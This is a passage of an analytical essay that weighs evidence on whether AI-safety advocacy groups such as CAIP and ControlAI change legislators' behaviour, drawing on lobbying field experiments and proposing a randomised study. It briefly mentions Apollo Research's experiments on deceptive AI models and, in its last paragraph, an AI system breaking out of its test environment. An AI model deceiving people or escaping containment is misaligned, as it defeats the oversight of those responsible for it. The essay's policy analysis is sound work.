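The group's record on commitments is shorter. Three offices accepted its edits, three quoted its endorsements, and the House science committee linked to some of those endorsements. None of the bills it edited became law. Green-Lowe, its director, blames this on the 118th Congress, which sat until January 2025 and which he says passed almost nothing. That is a fair excuse for any one bill, but a group that chooses to focus on Congress has to accept that most of its work won't lead to law.

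CAIP endorsed two congressional candidates who had pledged to promote AI safety. One of them, the New Jersey Republican Tom Kean Jr., later wrote to the heads of AI companies and pressed them on their voluntary security commitments. Green-Lowe says the letter echoed some of the language in CAIP's survey of candidates. This claim is easier for an outsider to check, because anyone with both documents can compare them.

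The shared wording would be evidence that CAIP influenced what Kean wrote, but it wouldn't show that CAIP made him care about the subject. CAIP had endorsed him because he was already willing to make the pledge. The companies had also made their commitments in public, so he had an obvious reason to ask about them.

CAIP was a failure if judged only by whether it got laws passed. But if its main purpose was to have trusted people in Washington once Congress wanted to act, it ran out of money before anyone could test whether that would work.

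### The dispute over funding advocacy

Green-Lowe thinks the closure was part of a wider mistake by AI safety funders. He estimated in 2025 that three people were researching US AI governance for every one advocating for it. A former colleague at CAIP thought five to one was more realistic, and estimated that advocacy received less than 3% of AI safety funding.

His argument starts from the claim that AI companies have bad incentives, which a research paper can't change. Congress can change them by law, and it rarely repeals its own laws, whereas a new president can cancel an executive order in a day. But legislators won't find the research by themselves. Somebody has to explain it to them, turn it into a proposal and keep coming back. Meanwhile, the companies are sending their own people. García Martínez quotes Green-Lowe's count for 2024 of 299 federal lobbyists at Amazon, Alphabet, Meta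 and OpenAI. (They also lobby about tax, competition and everything else that affects those companies.)

The argument for having some advocates is strong, but the ratio doesn't show how many there should be. A field might need three researchers for each advocate, or ten. Nobody has measured whether one more advocate would achieve more than one more researcher, which is what matters to a donor. García Martínez agrees that advocacy urgently needs more money but gives the ratio little weight.

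Advocacy and research also depend on each other. The commenter who looked up Ben Lake's speech noticed that he spent much of it on Apollo Research's experiments with deceptive AI models. An advocate may have brought the experiments to his attention, but researchers had to run them first.

Critics doubted CAIP as well as advocacy in general. Several people familiar with its funding thought its own shortcomings were the main problem. It had hired too quickly, put some people in the wrong jobs and lacked technical expertise. Disagreements about its direction contributed to two founding members leaving early. The former colleague who defended advocacy accepted these criticisms, and said of CAIP's impact that "we don't really know".

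A prospective donor raised another objection, adverse selection, arguing that if every major funder has considered a group and declined, an outsider should suspect that they know something unfavourable but are too polite to publish it. Green-Lowe replied that he would probably have accepted the funders' judgement if anyone had told him whom he had offended or which proposals were unrealistic. He said they told him only that CAIP was not a good use of money.

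Neither side can prove its case without the private information, but funders did pay for some advocacy. *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors* reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation had received large grants from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). This supports the view that funders objected more to CAIP in particular, or to its ambitious bill, than to lobbying.

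Some funders also worry that advocacy can do harm. A weak research paper mostly wastes its author's time, but a clumsy campaign might turn AI safety into a partisan cause, lock in a bad law or make staffers reluctant to meet the next group. CAIP worked with both parties to try to keep the issue from becoming partisan. Staffers seem less likely to turn away the next group if a good meeting makes them more interested. Bill Foster, for example, attended other AI safety events after visiting CAIP's demonstrations, although he was already interested in the subject.

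### What happened when constituents contacted legislators

Nobody has published a randomised experiment on whether briefings about extinction risk change legislators' positions. Political scientists have run such experiments on other subjects, mostly in US state legislatures.

Some of the most encouraging results concern contact from constituents. Daniel Bergan studied a New Hampshire campaign for a smoke-free workplace bill, in which supporters emailed randomly chosen legislators. He reported in 2009 that the emails substantially affected how the legislators voted. In a 2015 study, Bergan and Richard Cole had constituents phone randomly chosen Michigan legislators about an anti-bullying bill. The calls made legislators about 12 percentage points more likely to support the bill.

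These experiments measured votes, which matter more than signatures or polite replies. The legislators who heard from constituents were chosen at random, not because they already liked the bill. If 100 similar legislators received such calls, an effect of 12 percentage points would mean about 12 more votes.

AI advocates should expect a smaller effect in Congress or at Westminster than in New Hampshire's lower house, which has 400 members who each represent a few thousand people and have almost no staff. A few emails from local voters are much more noticeable there than in a congressional office that gets thousands. Few politicians also want to oppose a bill against bullying, whereas a bill to halt advanced AI would face determined opposition from companies and party leaders.

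ControlAI's emails are also at a disadvantage because most of them raise a general danger, whereas the constituents in New Hampshire and Michigan wanted a vote on a specific bill already before the legislature. The closest equivalent for AI would be residents contacting their members shortly before a vote on something like the FRONTIER Act.

Constituents might also help by telling legislators something they would not otherwise find out. *Understanding and Reducing Bias among Political and Social Elites* (Kalla, 2018) found in a field experiment that most state legislators were not interested in learning public opinion, and argued that they misjudged it as a result. This is discouraging for advocates who bring polls to a meeting, because a legislator who doesn't want to know what voters think may not care much when told.

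### What happened when lobbyists did

The results for lobbyists are mixed. For *Social Lobbying*, Christian Grose and his colleagues had a lobbying firm randomly divide California's legislators into three equal groups, which would be about 40 each. The firm requested office meetings with legislators in one group and meetings at a local restaurant with those in another, and did not contact the third. At each meeting, the lobbyist asked the legislator or a staffer to support a state policy and say so on social media.

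The researchers' Good Authority article, *When lobbyists and legislators socialize*, reports that support was more than 25 percentage points higher in the restaurant group than in either of the other groups. The restaurant meetings were least effective with legislators whose politics were far from those of the lobbyist's client.

Other researchers cite an effect of 12 points, less than half as large. They may treat legislators who were invited but never met the lobbyist differently, or use a different measure of support. Either figure would be a big gain from one meal. However, posting on social media is a small favour, which people may find harder to refuse someone they have just eaten with. One of the researchers was also a partner at a lobbying firm.

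Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer found no such success in *The Limits of Lobbying* (2023). They ran four experiments between 2016 and 2018 with three lobbyists who already had good relationships in the two legislatures where they worked. In each experiment, the lobbyist gave randomly selected legislators factual information about pending proposals.

The experiment most like an AI briefing took place in a southern state. A disabled veteran who campaigned on veterans' issues briefed some legislators in their offices, each on four bills chosen at random from 16. A staffer for the legislature's veterans' caucus gave other legislators the same information. The later experiments, in a northern state, used emails about funding for colleges and students.

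| Who provided the information | What the researchers measured | Comparison group | Contacted group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veteran, in person, 2016 | Co-sponsoring the bill | 16.3% | 13.5% |
| Caucus staffer, in person, 2016 | Co-sponsoring the bill | 16.3% | 26.7% |
| College lobbyist, by email, 2016 | Tweeting support | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| College lobbyist, by email and post, 2017 | Tweeting support | 3.4% | 2.4% |
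| Trade association president, by email, 2018 | Tweeting support | 0% | 0% |

None of the lobbyists detectably increased support, even though the veteran met 22 of the 24 legislators on his list. This is a warning to any group that treats getting the meeting as the difficult part.

The email experiments are less relevant to briefings. In two of them, everyone was asked to tweet and only some received the research sheet, so the researchers were testing the sheet. So few legislators tweeted that the researchers might not have detected an effect even if the sheet helped.

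The veteran's result is also less conclusive than it looks. A rough calculation from the published percentages gives a margin of error of about seven points, so his briefings could have done anything from reducing support by ten points to raising it by four. The true range is wider because each legislator appears in the data several times.

The staffer's success calls for similar caution. The raw gap is over ten points, but by chance the staffer had received a more popular mix of bills. After adjusting for this, Camp and colleagues put the effect at about four points. The veteran's results are barely compatible with an effect that large, so the experiment doesn't prove that the staffer was more persuasive. But the same staffer's briefings had raised co-sponsorship by about five points the year before, which makes the effect more believable.

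Camp and colleagues suggest that legislators are cautious about information from people with a cause. If so, AI advocates could do better by giving information to staff whom members already trust, such as committee counsels or parliamentary researchers, who can pass it on. The researchers also cite an experiment in which a phone call from an interest group's employee did not influence state legislators, but there was some evidence that calls from constituents did.

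An AI briefing differs from all of these because many of the people ControlAI meets have never heard the argument about superintelligence. The legislators who met the veteran knew what veterans were and probably had a view on helping them. New information could do more to change the minds of people who are new to the argument, but they could also need more than one meeting before acting on it.

Even a proven effect on individual legislators wouldn't show that lobbying changes laws. A group could win ten co-sponsors for a bill that the committee chair never schedules. Butler and Miller (2022), in *Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?*, note that few studies connect lobbying to bills' final outcomes, partly because few legislatures record which groups lobbied on each bill.

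### Why it is hard to give advocates the credit

Legislators' interest in AI grew while advocates were briefing them, but any of several other developments could have led a member to make a speech or introduce a bill without a briefing. ChatGPT became popular just before the first meetings in Washington, and AI companies warned about their own products. The Hugging Face break-in, Jacob Coxon's resignation and an election in which many voters were angry about data centres all happened in 2026.

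García Martínez acknowledges two such influences on her campaign. Deepfakes became a serious political issue after new tools let people create sexualised images on a large scale, and this led some parliamentarians to ask whether existing law was adequate. AI was also becoming more visible in everyday life. She expects both influences to grow, which will make it harder to tell what her briefings add.

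lgonza and the co-author accept that some signatories might have reached similar views without ControlAI. They still think it must have been the major contributor, because parliamentarians had acknowledged the extinction risk so strongly only in the UK. The comparison between countries is a sensible one to make. However, most of the acknowledgements they count are signatures on a statement that ControlAI offered only to British legislators, so members elsewhere could not have signed it. Britain had also hosted the first international AI safety summit and set up a government institute to study the risks.

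ControlAI's influence is clearest in actions that depended on its help. The statement would not exist without the group, and Lord Hunt and Baroness Foster thanked ControlAI during a Lords debate. It is harder to know how much ControlAI changed the signatories' opinions. One of the supporters named on its website, Viscount Camrose, is a former minister for AI and almost certainly knew the subject already.

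Comparing legislators who accepted a briefing with those who didn't would not show whether the briefing changed what they did, because those who accept are probably more interested to begin with. Groups also choose whom to approach. *Lobbying and Democracy* (2025), a working paper on Congress, uses campaign contributions as a stand-in for lobbying contacts and finds that conservative groups are more likely to lobby members from more conservative districts. A simple comparison might therefore credit lobbyists with votes that members would have cast anyway. Using a model, the paper estimates that lobbying has a modest effect on votes.

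### An experiment that could separate the causes

A group that can't brief everyone at once could randomise the order. It might list 400 offices, invite a random half in the first six months, and invite the rest afterwards. During those six months, both halves would be exposed to the same headlines, polls and companies. Any difference in what they did that was too large to be chance would therefore come from the invitations and briefings.

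The researchers would need to compare all the offices invited, including those that declined, with all those still waiting. Otherwise they would be comparing keen offices with a mixture of keen and uninterested ones. They should also decide in advance what to count, such as co-sponsoring a bill, asking a question about loss of control or mentioning it in a speech. The people reading the speeches should not know which offices the group had briefed.

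Signatures are an awkward measure because ControlAI usually asks for them during the meeting. If only the briefed offices heard about the statement, they would sign it more often. Sending the same written request to both the briefed and unbriefed halves would show whether the briefing itself made legislators more willing to sign.

The main difficulty is the number of offices. Suppose one in ten invited offices accepts a meeting and half of those then act, so that 5% of invited offices act, compared with 1% of those waiting. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, the researchers would need about 280 offices in each group, or 560 in total, which is slightly more than Congress has.

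Randomising only offices that have already agreed to a meeting would be far more efficient. The group could meet a random half straight away and the rest three months later. About 50 offices in each half would be enough to detect a rise from 5% to 25%, and ControlAI has held enough meetings in Britain to make this realistic. The result would apply only to legislators willing to meet, but those are the ones advocates brief anyway.

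Legislators in the waiting half might still hear the argument from colleagues. García Martínez says that ControlAI's support spread this way, so the experiment could understate the effect of a successful briefing. Researchers could randomise whole state legislatures instead, since legislators from different states seldom meet, but they would need many states.

Advocates may also be reluctant to put off meeting an important committee chair for months. Camp and colleagues left some party leaders out of the randomisation because their lobbyist could not risk not meeting them. An AI group could do the same and randomise the rest, but it would learn nothing about how meetings affect the people with the most control over a bill.

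The experiment could show that briefings produce commitments, but probably not that they produce laws, because a legislature passes or rejects a bill only once. It could also test Green-Lowe's idea that early relationships become valuable in a crisis. If another AI system broke out of its test environment during those months, the researchers could compare how many briefed and unbriefed offices called for a hearing or backed a bill in the following weeks.
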